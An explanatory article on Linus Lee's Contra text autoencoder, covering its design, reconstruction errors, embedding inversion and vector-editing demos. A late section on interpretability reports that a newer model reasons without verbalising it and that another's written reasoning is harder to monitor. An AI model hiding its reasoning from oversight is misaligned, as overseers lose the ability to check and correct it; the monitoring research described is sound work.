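# Linus Lee's text autoencoder and his experiments in editing text through embeddings

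## What Lee built and how the autoencoder works

Contra, also called Bottleneck T5, is a family of language models that Linus Lee, then a research engineer at the software company Notion, released in October 2023. Each model is a text autoencoder, in which an encoder turns a passage of English into a fixed-length list of numbers and a decoder turns such a list back into a passage. Lee built Contra so that a person could edit a passage by changing its numbers and decoding the result. "Steerable" refers to this kind of editing in the title of the project report listed on Lee's *Research* page, "Contra: a steerable latent variable model for language".

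Lee's background was in building web apps, which he called "the furthest thing you can be from training models" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Interfacing with AI, with Linus Lee of Notion*. At the start of 2022 he took a year off work to study tools for reading and writing. He spent the first half of it on older language-processing methods and turned to language models around May or June. That year he was also the first Researcher in Residence at the New York investor Betaworks, according to Betaworks' *How to Think in the Third Millennium*. He joined Notion after the year ended. The editing idea is older than the released models. Every's December 2022 profile, *Linus Lee Is Living With AI*, describes a demo in which the user drags a sentence in different directions to make it longer or shorter.

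Lee's demos grew out of a complaint about prompting. In his conference talk *The Hidden Life of Embeddings*, Lee (2023) said that writing instructions to a language model feels like steering a car "from the backseat with a pool noodle". The driver has some influence on the car, but only through several layers. A writer who wants a slightly shorter paragraph has to describe the change in words and hope the model interprets them as intended.

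In *Seeing Like a Language Model*, Lee (2024) compares editing text to editing sound. A raw recording is a wave, and about the only easy change to make to a wave is to its volume. Sound engineers therefore work on a spectrogram, which splits the sound into frequencies and lets them bring out the range where the voices lie. Lee hypothesizes that language models already represent text in some comparable form, where a complicated change of wording becomes a simple operation on numbers.

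Lee's mid-2022 prototypes could group texts by the similarity of their numbers, or find points between two texts, but he had no way to tell what any one list of numbers represented. A decoder partly solves this by turning the list into readable words. But it decodes the whole list at once, so it doesn't show what a 0.8 in one particular place means.

### Embeddings, and why most of them come without a decoder

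An embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that a model computes to represent a piece of text or an image. If the list had only two numbers, one could plot each text as a point on a sheet of paper. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many to picture, but one can still measure the distance between two points, find their midpoint, or add one vector to another. The space of all the vectors a model can use in this way is the latent space, which Lee also calls the embedding space.

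Most people who use embeddings use them for search. The software computes a vector for each document and one for the query, then returns the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's. According to the *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, search models typically have only an encoder, which developers train to give similar texts similar vectors. Search doesn't require turning vectors back into text, so developers don't train a decoder.

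The training goal matters as much as the missing part. Suppose two reports of the same football match land close together, as they should. Nothing in that goal penalises the encoder for dropping the score. Montero, Pappas and Smith (2021), in *Sentence Bottleneck Autoencoders from Transformer Language Models*, make the general point that existing sentence embeddings cannot guarantee a perfect reconstruction of the input. (A good deal of detail may survive anyway. Lee later got recognisable text out of OpenAI's search embeddings.)

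An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input. Montero and colleagues write this as dec(enc(x)) = x′, where x is the original text, enc(x) is its vector and x′ is the decoder's reconstruction. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to maximize the probability the decoder gives the original text.

### From a passage to one vector

Lee started from the "LM-adapted" version of T5 v1.1, according to *Bottleneck T5*, his documentation page for the models on Hugging Face. T5 is a Google language model that already has an encoder and a decoder. Google first trained it to fill gaps in web text, then trained the LM-adapted version further to continue a text, so its decoder could already write running prose. Lee conceded to The Cognitive Revolution that by 2024 T5 was no longer cutting-edge, but he still thought it rock-solid for fine-tuning. *T5Gemma* (Zhang, Suganthan and Hora, 2025) presents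 a newer family of Google models that returns to the encoder-decoder design.

T5 divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its encoder produces one vector for each token. In ordinary T5, the decoder can use all of these vectors as it writes. Lee wanted an autoencoder that represents the whole passage in a single vector, but a decoder with access to every token's vector could copy the passage token by token without needing one.

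Lee closed off that route with attention pooling, which is a kind of weighted average. The model scores each token's vector against a query vector, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the token vectors in those proportions:

z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here the v's are the token vectors (after a learned transformation), the a's are the weights, and z is the embedding. A plain average would give "the" as much weight as the title of a novel. In the version of Contra with 1,024-number embeddings, this step reduces a passage of 512 tokens from 524,288 numbers to 1,024. This is the bottleneck the name refers to, since the decoder receives information about the passage only through z.

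It is uncertain how much the learned weights help. Montero and colleagues compared pooling methods on a standard test of sentence similarity, scored by rank correlation with human judgments. Attention pooling scored 81.88, slightly higher than the plain average's 80.78, but the test is weak evidence of how well a decoder could rebuild the text.

The encoder then scales the vector to length 1, and the model does the same to any vector a user hands to the decoder. This sounds like housekeeping, but it shapes every edit. All usable embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere, where only the direction of a vector counts. Suppose a user adds α times a direction d, itself of length 1 and at right angles to the original embedding z. After rescaling, the decoder receives

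(z + αd) / √(1 + α²)

The cosine similarity between this vector and the original is 1/√(1 + α²). A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and the similarity falls to 0.89 for α = 0.5, 0.71 for α = 1 and 0.45 for α = 2. So the more a user turns up one attribute, the smaller the original's share of the vector the decoder gets.

### From the vector back to text

A T5 decoder writes one token at a time. At each step it uses self-attention to account for the text so far, and cross-attention to draw on the encoder's output. In cross-attention, the decoder's current state normally acts as a query, and the token vectors that match it best get the most weight.

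With a single vector there is nothing to choose from. The one candidate gets a weight of 1 whatever the query is, so, as Montero and colleagues show, the layer returns exactly the same output at every position in the text. Their remedy is a gate:

gₜ = σ(GQₜ + G′z)

oₜ = gₜ ⊙ Wz

Qₜ is the decoder's state at position t, and G, G′ and W are learned matrices. The function σ maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gate therefore scales each entry of the transformed embedding separately, and the scaling can change at each token. While the decoder writes a book's title, the gate can let through the entries relevant to the title and shrink others.

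A decoder without the gate could still work, since its self-attention distinguishes positions and later layers can combine that information with the constant signal. Montero and colleagues adopted the gate because it did better in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures for the difference. Lee also lists gated cross-attention as a part of Contra, and in the talk he described it as a "special kind of gated layer" that draws on the embedding.

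The decoding code that Lee published takes an odd detour. The generation routine it calls starts from a text, and Lee wanted to start from a vector. So the code does this:

1. It embeds a dummy text consisting of one full stop. Call the result e.
2. It subtracts e from the vector z that the user wants to decode, and stores the difference, z − e, inside the model.
3. It runs the model on the full stop. The encoder produces e again, the model adds the stored difference, and e + (z − e) = z.

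The full stop's embedding cancels out, so the decoder receives the target vector. Another dummy text would work just as well. The model class is called BottleneckT5LMWithPerturb because the code decodes every vector by perturbing the embedding of a full stop.

That code sets the decoder to pick each token at random, weighted by probability, from the most likely candidates that together make up 90% of the total probability. The same vector can therefore produce different wordings on different runs. When a passage in Lee's examples changes after an edit, some of the change may come from this randomness, and a single before-and-after pair isn't enough to separate the two effects.

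### Training and sizes

Lee trained Contra on English Wikipedia articles filtered for length, in a single pass through the data. He randomly masked 30% of the tokens in the encoder's input and trained the decoder to produce the full passage, which makes Contra a denoising autoencoder. Montero and colleagues masked half as many tokens, following the procedure of BERT, an earlier Google language model.

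The bottleneck alone doesn't explain the structure of the space, because the vector is in principle large enough to store the whole passage word for word, so lack of room doesn't force the model to keep the meaning and drop the rest. T5 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so recording 512 tokens exactly takes roughly 7,700 bits, while 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each provide nearly 33,000. An autoencoder that stored text in some arbitrary code might reconstruct it perfectly and still be useless for editing, because a small change to a valid vector could decode to an unrelated text or to none.

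Masking makes a code like that hard to use. The same passage appears with different words missing, so the encoder produces somewhat different vectors, and the decoder has to reconstruct the same text from all of them. While the bottleneck compresses the passage into one vector, masking means that the region around that vector must also decode to sensible prose. The encoder also has to infer missing words from their surroundings, which rewards it for capturing topic, grammar and style. However, this is an argument from the design, since all four released models were trained with masking. Measuring the effect would require a version trained without it.

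Lee warns that because the models were trained on Wikipedia, they do best on encyclopedic text and may do worse on heavily technical or conversational writing.

The four versions differ in size:

| Version | Parameters | Numbers in each embedding |
|---|---|---|
| small | 60 million | 512 |
| base | 220 million | 768 |
| large | 770 million | 1,024 |
| xl | 3 billion | 2,048 |

Lee introduces this list with a range of 330 million to 3 billion parameters, which must be a mistake, since the list starts at 60 million and has no 330 million model. The listed counts are the nominal sizes of the T5 models Lee started from, and the true counts are probably a little higher. The weights file for the large version is 3.28 gigabytes, according to the file list for *contra-bottleneck-t5-large-wikipedia*, which Lee maintains under the username thesephist. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 820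 million parameters, enough above the nominal size to include the pooling and gating layers.

Lee recommends starting with the large version as the best balance of size and quality. In the October talk, he used the xl version, which has a 2,048-number embedding. All four versions accept up to 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The day after Lee updated the documentation, Willison (2023) pointed his readers to the model in *Bottleneck T5 Text Autoencoder*, noting that it returns the original text "or a close imitation".

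### The closest forerunner

Much of this design had been published two years earlier. AUTOBOT, a model by Montero and colleagues, also uses attention to pool a transformer's token vectors into one, feeds that vector to a decoder through a gate, and learns by restoring masked text. Fraser (2021) led a similar community project on Hugging Face that fitted a small autoencoder module to T5-base and trained a demonstration model on lines of Python code. It is unclear whether Lee took his design from any of these. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had got stuck, read a number of papers and combined pieces of them, but he didn't name the papers.

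The two models differ in what they train. AUTOBOT's encoder is RoBERTa, a language model that has no decoder. Montero and colleagues froze it and trained only the pooling step and a new one-layer decoder, for 100,000 steps on books and Wikipedia. This takes little compute, but the pooling step can only draw on what RoBERTa already computes. Lee fine-tuned a model that came with a full decoder, and he doesn't mention freezing any of it. If the encoder was free to change, training could have adapted its output to the bottleneck. That may help with passages of several sentences, whereas AUTOBOT was designed for single sentences.

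Unlike Contra, AUTOBOT has published scores. Without labelled training data, its embeddings scored 58.49 on the sentence-similarity test, far above the 46.35 for averaged BERT vectors but barely above the 58.02 for averaged vectors from GloVe, a much older method that gives each word one fixed vector. With labelled data, they scored 78.59, compared with 76.89 for a comparable model built specifically for sentence embeddings.

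The test more relevant to Lee's work involved changing the sentiment of Yelp reviews. Montero and colleagues used 100 example sentences to compute a "sentiment vector", the difference between the embeddings of negative and positive sentences. They added multiples of this vector to the embeddings of other reviews and decoded the results. A classifier judged whether the sentiment had changed, and a second measure tracked how much of the original wording remained. AUTOBOT, which had never trained on Yelp, did about as well as an older denoising autoencoder trained on Yelp. After some training on Yelp, it did better than the older model wherever more than 40% of the edits succeeded. Lee built many of Contra's editing directions in much the same way, from the averages of example texts.

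## How much of a text one vector keeps

Lee published three sample reconstructions with the models, all from the large version. The first input, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", comes back word for word. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because T5's original training data almost certainly contained the phrase many times, so the vector only has to identify the phrase for the decoder to reproduce it.

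In the second input, Lee greets the reader, gives his name and says he thinks a lot about "latent spaces of neural network models". The output has no greeting, and its writer is "named after Linus" and thinks about "neural networks of latent space models". The third input advertises Notion as a space "where you can think, write, and plan". In the output, it is a place "where you can think, plan, and spend time". The output mentions writing one sentence later and omits a clause about running an entire company. It keeps the dash near the end and the closing phrase, "exactly the way you want".

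The outputs keep the topic, most of the vocabulary, the punctuation and the general shape of the sentences, but the relations between the words change. Nearly every content word of "latent spaces of neural network models" appears in the output, but the phrase now means something else. Pooling may be part of the reason. A weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the vector can record which noun belongs to which only if the encoder has already included that information in the individual token vectors. This is a guess, and three examples can't settle it. Each output is also one random draw from the decoder, so decoding the same vector twenty times and keeping the errors that recur would better show what the vector lacks.

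### A comparison with SONAR

One user of text autoencoders ran a short technical paragraph through Contra and two other systems. SONAR, which Meta released in August 2023, did best. Like Contra, SONAR is a single-vector text autoencoder that accepts up to 512 tokens. Meta built it from a multilingual translation model, with 24 layers each in the encoder and decoder. Meta trained it to translate, repair damaged text, place translations of the same sentence close together, and match speech to text. The user estimated that this training took about 100 billion tokens.

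The test paragraph named the three models and gave their vector lengths, 1,024 numbers for the first two and 1,536 for the third. SONAR changed "encoded then decoded" to "coded and then decoded" and otherwise returned the paragraph almost unchanged. In Contra's output, the models' names became "SONAR2, TomatoBox, and Text4Loaded" and the lengths became "1025 pixels" and 536.

The details Contra invented resemble the originals. "TomatoBox" replaces "T5 Bottleneck" and shares its initials, "Text4Loaded" replaces "Text2Vec", and 536 is 1536 without its first digit. The vector apparently encoded that three names came in a row, along with some rough information about their spelling, and the decoder filled their places with something of the right kind.

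The comparison puts Contra at a disadvantage. Lee had warned that technical text might fall outside what the models handle well, and made-up software names are very different from an encyclopedia's vocabulary. The comparison also used only one paragraph. The third system, vec2text, ran without the correction steps it depends on, and its output contained the names "TENSEX, SON and VEX". Still, vector length can't explain SONAR's lead over Contra, since both models used 1,024 numbers. SONAR's much larger training run seems the most likely cause, though the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

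The same user gave SONAR a longer paragraph, which mentioned that one can "embed in French and decode in English". In SONAR's output, the vectors can be "decoded into French and encoded into English". This reverses the relation while using the right words, much as in Lee's sentence about himself. For editing text this way, that is arguably a worse error than "TomatoBox", because a reader without the original wouldn't notice it.

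In a follow-up comment, the user described adding random noise to SONAR's vectors. The text began to break down once the noise was more than about half as long as the vector, or once the cosine similarity to the original fell below about 0.9. These thresholds are consistent, because random noise in 1,024 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given vector, and adding a right-angled vector half as long lowers the similarity to 0.89. The tests were informal and the threshold varied a lot from text to text, but the results suggest that SONAR doesn't store a passage in the fine decimals of its numbers, where a small disturbance would destroy it. The length of the passage appears to matter more. The user read Meta's later experiments with SONAR vectors as showing that quality declines for segments longer than roughly 250 characters, though the measure used counts only overlapping runs of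 words.

### Reading OpenAI's embeddings with Contra's decoder

OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, like most search models, came with no decoder. Lee wanted to know whether Contra's decoder could read its vectors anyway.

He put a linear adapter between the two models. If e is the 1,536-number vector from OpenAI's model, the adapter computes

z = We

where W is a single learned matrix, and Contra's decoder then writes text from z. Lee trained the adapter to make the decoder reproduce the original text. For the 2,048-number version of Contra that he used in the talk, W has about 3.1 million entries, roughly a thousandth of the model's 3 billion parameters.

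He tried it on a one-sentence description of *Diaspora*, Greg Egan's novel about post-human artificial intelligences. The output was less faithful than Contra's reconstruction from its own embedding, but it kept the word "Diaspora", the pattern of a book title in quotation marks, and the general topic, including a mention of rogue AI. Lee said Egan's name also came out roughly right on some runs. He gave no success rate, and the demonstration used one text.

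The adapter's simplicity matters more here than the quality of its output. A linear map can rotate, stretch and flatten a space, but it has to treat every region alike, because W(a + b) = Wa + Wb. If adding a vector d in OpenAI's space makes a text more pessimistic, the adapter turns d into the same displacement Wd whether the text is a novel or a football report. So if a single matrix carries topic and title across, the two models must already arrange that information in a similar way, although different companies trained them for different purposes. Lee's result supports this only for the details that came through. A missing detail may still be in OpenAI's vector in a form that no single matrix can extract.

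The details that did appear need some care too. At each step the decoder estimates the probability of the next token given the vector and the text so far:

P(text | z) = P(w₁ | z) × P(w₂ | w₁, z) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, z) × …

When z doesn't determine the next word, the decoder relies on the text so far. After "a science fiction novel by", a decoder trained on a great deal of Wikipedia will write an author's name whatever the vector contains. Once it has written "Diaspora", it may produce "Greg Egan" from what it learned in training. The title is better evidence of what z kept, since few novels about post-human intelligences are called that. A cleaner test would use a few hundred texts with invented titles and authors, and count how often the decoder reproduced the title and how often the author.

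### Guessing, re-embedding and correcting

Vec2text, which John Morris and colleagues published in 2023, deals with invented detail by checking the output against the vector. It works in a loop:

1. A first model reads the target embedding and writes a guess at the text.
2. The system sends the guess through the original embedding model, which gives the guess its own embedding.
3. A second model, which Morris and colleagues fine-tuned from T5-base, receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two and the text of the guess. From these it writes a better guess.
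4. The loop returns to step 2, for up to 50 rounds.

If the first guess has the wrong author, its embedding will usually be some distance from the target, and the second model is trained to reword the guess in ways that close such gaps. Lee's adapter has no such step, so its decoder generates the text once, without comparing the result with OpenAI's vector.

Vec2text exactly recovered 60% of 32-token texts from their ada-002 embeddings, but only 8% of 128-token texts. The average BLEU scores, which measure overlap in words and short phrases from 0 to 100, were 83.4 for the short texts and 55 for the long ones. The errors must bunch together, with some passages recovered whole and others badly wrong. If each token had an independent 98% chance of being right, about 52% of the short texts and 8% of the long ones would be recovered exactly, so length alone could account for most of the fall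 in exact recovery. But BLEU scores would then be around 95, well above the actual averages.

Even so, these figures show that a vector from a search model trained without a decoder can hold the complete wording of a sentence or two. Lee's demo could only suggest this.

Lee needed texts paired with their OpenAI embeddings to train the adapter, and vec2text has to query the embedding model again for every guess. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from one model's space into another's without paired examples or access to the encoder that had produced them. This is possible only if the distances between texts follow a similar pattern in both spaces, so that the spaces can be aligned by shape.

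Jha and colleagues' method learns a shared space and uses it to translate one model's vectors into another's. The translated vectors had high cosine similarity to the ones the second model would have produced. This held across models with different designs, sizes and training data. They connect this result to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that different models converge on one underlying structure of meaning. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations, the kind of map Lee used.

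This result supports Lee's experiment. His adapter had 3.1 million adjustable entries and plenty of paired examples, so one could suspect that it had forced an agreement between two unrelated spaces. A method that never sees a pair can't force such an agreement. The result also means that someone who steals a database containing only vectors can learn enough to classify the documents and infer some of their attributes. This reveals less than the exact wording that vec2text recovers, and it fits the pattern in Contra's own errors, where the subject of a text is easier to recover than its details.

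### Reading a language model's internal activity

A language model also computes vectors, called activations, as it works, and researchers would like to read them for the same reason Lee wanted to read embeddings. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool for this, which they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Contra turns text into a vector and back into text, whereas a natural language autoencoder starts and ends with a vector. One copy of the language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

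Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure it as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can get a text's theme right and its particulars wrong, as with "TomatoBox". One description of a passage about Korean historical records cited a historical source that the passage never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the autoencoder trained on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details.

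Rebuilding the activation from the description gives some check on this, a little like vec2text's re-embedding. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from a description, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. The difference was too noisy to judge any one claim.

An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the words in the middle are true. Anthropic's method starts by training on descriptions that Claude writes. The experimenters repeated it on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, but asked Claude for false descriptions. After the full training, this autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for a normally trained one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Its score may be high partly because even the false descriptions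 usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the paragraph about the last word reached 67%. Only 7.6% of the normally trained version's claims were plausible, so the small model and small dataset probably exaggerate the problem.

The descriptions can still be useful as leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly identified the user's first language as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading for themes and confirming findings by other methods. It also notes that the tool writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, which made it too expensive in May for large-scale monitoring during training.

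Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, so reading a model's written output may reveal less. OpenAI has similarly reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

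## Moving an embedding and reading the result

Most of the October 2023 talk was about changing an embedding before decoding it. Lee encoded the sentence about *Diaspora* with the 2,048-number version of Contra, changed the vector in several ways and decoded each result. He claims in the models' documentation that such changes can edit a text's "length, tone, structure, or topic". Some of the demos support that claim much better than others.

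### Blurring one vector

The simplest control picks random points around an embedding, within a radius the user sets, and decodes them. The decoded versions of the *Diaspora* sentence stayed related to the original, but they lost the title and changed the author's surname. Lee called this a "semantic blur" and admitted it was "kind of boring".

Random noise makes a poor editing tool because it barely moves the embedding in any particular direction. Two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only 1/√2048, or about 0.022, so adding noise of length 0.5 moves the embedding only about 0.011 along a given direction, such as one for shorter text. The title probably changes first because many other titles would suit almost the same vector, whereas a new topic would take a larger and more coordinated movement.

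Blurred vectors also lie further from each other than from the original. For noise of length r, two blurred vectors typically have a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + r²). At r = 0.5 that is 0.80, compared with 0.89 between either one and the original, so blurred outputs can look more different from each other than from the original.

Some of the variation may not come from the blur, because Contra's published code picks words at random even when the radius is zero. Robin Sloan's *Voyages in sentence space* (2018), built on an autoencoder for sentences from science fiction, had a control similar to the blur, a slider that ran from "closer to home" to "further afield". At the lowest setting every output was identical, so users could see what the autoencoder lost before they added any noise. Lee's unblurred reconstruction kept the title, but he showed only one, so either the noise or the decoder's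 random choices could have removed Egan's surname.

Lee describes an earlier use of nearby variations in *Thinking in neighborhoods* (2022). He gave a model a sentence about generation ships, spacecraft on which several generations live and die before arrival. One output compared interstellar distances to the vastness of the ocean, and another speculated that planets are themselves a kind of generation ship. Lee had begun to think of each sentence he wrote as one of many he could have picked, so the variations didn't need to be faithful to be useful. Some changed the topic but kept the tone and structure. In the *Diaspora* demo, the details were lost before the topic, so what a variation preserves may depend on the model and the kind of movement as well as the distance.

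### Directions from averaged examples

Lee then pushed the *Diaspora* embedding in a direction he had computed for shortening text. The outputs became shorter but kept the general topic, and pushing further shortened them again. On a canvas, he generated several shortened versions, copied one he liked and made the copy more negative. The canvas keeps each version in view, so a writer can return to any of them and branch off again. The publication *Every* describes a 2022 demo that already let Lee vary a sentence's positivity and politeness.

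Lee said that he found these directions by "giving examples and calculating centroids", where a centroid is the average of a group of vectors. In its simplest form the recipe is

d = mean(examples with the attribute) − mean(examples without it)

z′ = normalise(z + αd)

Here α again sets the strength of the edit, and "normalise" is Contra's usual rescaling to length 1. Averaging is supposed to cancel every difference between the groups except the chosen attribute. Suppose that embeddings had just three numbers, standing for football, brevity and fiction:

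| Text | Football | Brevity | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short match report | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Long match report | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Short novel summary | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Long novel summary | 0 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

The short texts average (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) and the long ones (0.4, −0.6, 0.4). Both groups contain the same topics, so the topic coordinates cancel when we subtract the long average from the short one, leaving (0, 1.2, 0). Scaled to a unit vector, this is (0, 1, 0). Adding this direction to the long novel summary with α = 1 and normalising gives (0, 0.45, 0.89), which represents a short text that is still about a novel.

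Suppose all the short examples are match reports and all the long ones are novel summaries. The difference becomes (0.8, 1.2, −0.8), or about (0.49, 0.73, −0.49) when scaled to length 1. The same edit turns the long novel summary into (0.82, 0.22, 0.53), which is shorter but more about football than fiction. The columns of a real embedding aren't labeled, so we couldn't see this change of topic from the numbers. Even with balanced topics, short passages tend to have fewer names, dates and subordinate clauses than long ones, so a "shorter" direction probably also makes text plainer. A writer who wants a shorter paragraph may not mind, but this weakens the claim that the direction represents length.

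In a 2025 project on SONAR, trainees in AI safety research took two sequences of filler tokens, one with "dog" in fourth place and the other with "cat". They subtracted the "dog" sequence's vector from the "cat" sequence's and added the difference to the vector for "dog a bit dog b". The decoder wrote "cat a bit cat b". They then put "dog" in first place in both sequences and recomputed the difference. The new direction changed only the second dog, turning "dog is happy dog now" into "dog is happy cat now". Someone who tested only sentences with one dog could take either direction to mean "dog to cat".

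### Reading a direction without decoding

A direction can also measure a text. The dot product

s = z · d

multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which shows how far the embedding extends along the direction. Lee compared the neutral *Diaspora* description with a pessimistic rewrite by ChatGPT, full of futile quests and the "abyss of nihilism". The rewrite lay much further along the negative direction. The two texts scored about the same for length and artistic subject matter, and the rewrite's vocabulary seemed somewhat more elaborate. Lee noted that a single score "by itself doesn't mean anything", so only the comparison is informative.

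Unlike an edit, this test doesn't depend on the decoder's random choices, because Contra's encoder gives a text the same vector every time. But the scores can still affect one another if their directions overlap. If the directions for negativity and elaborate vocabulary had a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving a text by 0.5 along the first would raise its score on the second by 0.15, even if nothing else changed. The pessimistic rewrite does sound fancier, so Lee's reading may be correct, but one pair of texts isn't enough to distinguish a real change in vocabulary from an overlap between the directions.

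A direction that measures a property of the text well also may not work for editing that property. The SONAR experimenters embedded about 300 English sentences and their Spanish translations. The difference between each English vector and its Spanish counterpart was small, but it had nearly the same length and direction every time. Adding the average difference to an English vector produced a vector almost identical to the Spanish one, but had no effect on the decoded text. SONAR's decoder receives the output language as a separate instruction, which may be why it can ignore this part of the vector.

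### Splicing and interpolation

In his next demo, Lee embedded the *Diaspora* description and the opening of his own short story about a calm old town on the Mediterranean coast. He then joined roughly the first thousand numbers of one vector to the last thousand of the other. The decoder wrote readable sentences that mixed the topics, tone and punctuation of both passages, though Lee said that one would naively expect gibberish. As with the blur, the output preserved the form of a title better than its wording. Some sentences opened with a quoted title, as the *Diaspora* description did, but the titles on Lee's screen included "The Parasite" and "The Viceperia".

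The splice is less strange than it looks. Call the two embeddings a and b, each of length 1, with cosine similarity c. Suppose that information is spread evenly, so that each half of the coordinates contributes half of each vector's squared length and half of the dot product a · b. The spliced vector then has length 1, and its similarity to a is

½ + c/2 = (1 + c)/2

The splice's first half matches a exactly and contributes ½ to its similarity to a. The second half comes from b and contributes c/2, so the total is (1 + c)/2, and the similarity to b is the same. The ordinary midpoint, (a + b)/2, has a similarity of √((1 + c)/2) to each parent after normalising. For c = 0.6, the splice scores 0.80 and the midpoint 0.89.

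The splice is therefore a rough average. It equals the midpoint plus a leftover vector at right angles to it, and for c = 0.6 the leftover is half as long as the midpoint. That is about the noise level at which SONAR's text began to break down in the informal tests. Contra's tolerance may be different, and Lee didn't give the similarity of his two passages, but a readable mixture is roughly what one would expect from this calculation. Such a mixture doesn't show that one half of the vector stores structure and the other topic. If splicing the odd-numbered coordinates of one vector with the even-numbered coordinates of the other gave similar mixtures, that would be evidence against any such division.

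Readability is weak evidence too, because the decoder is a language model and tends to write plausible language. It can produce fluent text from a vector that doesn't represent any coherent passage. When the SONAR experimenters tried to change "dog a bit dog b" into "dog a apple dog b", the decoder wrote "dog a likes dog b", putting a verb where the sentence needed one.

Ordinary interpolation moves from one vector to the other in steps:

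p(t) = (1 − t)a + tb, with t between 0 and 1

These points lie on a straight line through the inside of the sphere, and Contra's decoder rescales each of them to length 1. Every p(t) is a sum of a and b with weights that aren't negative, so it lies in the plane of the two vectors and within the angle between them. Rescaling changes only its length, so the point lands on the shortest arc from a to b. The exception is a pair of exactly opposite vectors, whose midpoint is zero and has no direction. The steps along the arc are slightly uneven. For c = 0.6, the angle between a and b is 53.1 degrees, and the point a quarter of the way along the line lands at 12.5 degrees, where even steps would put it at 13.3. Willison called blending two completely different sentences one of the "fascinating tricks" in Lee's notebook.

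Sloan had called these sequences "sentence gradients". One in *Voyages in sentence space* goes from "I went looking for adventure" through "I stared after midnight" and "I get definitely" to "I never returned". Sloan wasn't sure such a gradient made sense and thought it probably wasn't useful, but found the space worth exploring. Lee named his Betaworks presentation "Sentence Gradients", and his *Research* page lists it as his first public demo of this work.

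The arc is geometrically smooth, but the ideas along it may not be the ones a person would choose. *Interpolated Text Embeddings* describes a project that used no decoder. For each intermediate vector, the program looked up the nearest unused sentence in about a hundred popular books from Project Gutenberg. The path from "They went by the ocean" to "They went over the mountain tops" began with people washing by the sea in the *Odyssey* and ended at the foot of a mountain in *Don Quixote*. No sentence in between mentioned fields, though a person might have expected them. Proper names also strongly influenced the matches, and many nearest neighbours came from the same novel and shared its characters. The project used one very small embedding model and could return only sentences from the books. That second limit was also useful, because the program couldn't invent a convincing intermediate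 sentence the way a decoder can.

### Editing images with captions

For the image demos, Lee used CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds images and captions in the same space. Karlo, an image generator from the Korean company Kakao Brain, turned the edited vectors back into pictures. Lee generated six images between a photograph of himself and his cartoon avatar, and they became more cartoonish in fairly smooth steps.

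He then edited the picture using words. Starting from the image vector z, he subtracted the embedding of a caption about a smiling man and added one about a very sad, crying man:

z′ = normalise(z + β(t_sad − t_smiling))

Both captions describe a photo of a man, so most of what they share cancels, including anything that marks a vector as coming from text instead of an image. This should leave mainly the change of expression. Lee lowered β because he had found that text vectors needed more care. The generated face looked markedly sad.

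Lee next added a photograph of a beach, but no beach appeared in the result. Unlike the previous edit, this one added a whole embedding without subtracting a comparable one. After normalising, z + βb lies on the arc between z and b, so adding the beach interpolates towards the beach photograph. This brings in the photograph's light and composition along with the sand, and removes some of the man. Subtracting a similar photograph without a beach might have worked better. The weight could also have been too small, or Karlo could have caused the failure, and one attempt isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. Lee also showed successful images he had prepared beforehand, and the failed beach is a useful reminder that selecting examples can hide many failures.

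### From a changed output to a meaning

The shortening demo is Lee's best evidence that a direction changes the feature it is labeled with, because he moved the embedding along that direction twice and the text got shorter each time. If the direction had no effect and each version were a single random sample, the reconstruction and the two edits would still get progressively shorter one time in six. Lee drew several samples at each step, so his result is less likely than that to have happened by chance.

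But a larger push also leaves less of the original text's information in the vector, which might make the decoder's output vaguer and shorter whatever the direction. A random push of the same size would test this. So would a push the opposite way, which should lengthen the text if the direction itself matters. The centroid method also needs checking, because it produces a direction for any two groups of texts, even arbitrary ones. If two groups of 50 texts have unit vectors pointing in unrelated directions, their averages will typically differ by a vector of length √(2/50) = 0.2. Scaled to length 1, that vector looks like any other direction. Shuffling the labels on Lee's examples and repeating the edits would show how much of the effect depends on the attribute. Lee gave no success rates for his text edits. The Yelp test by Montero and colleagues came closer to the kind of evidence needed.

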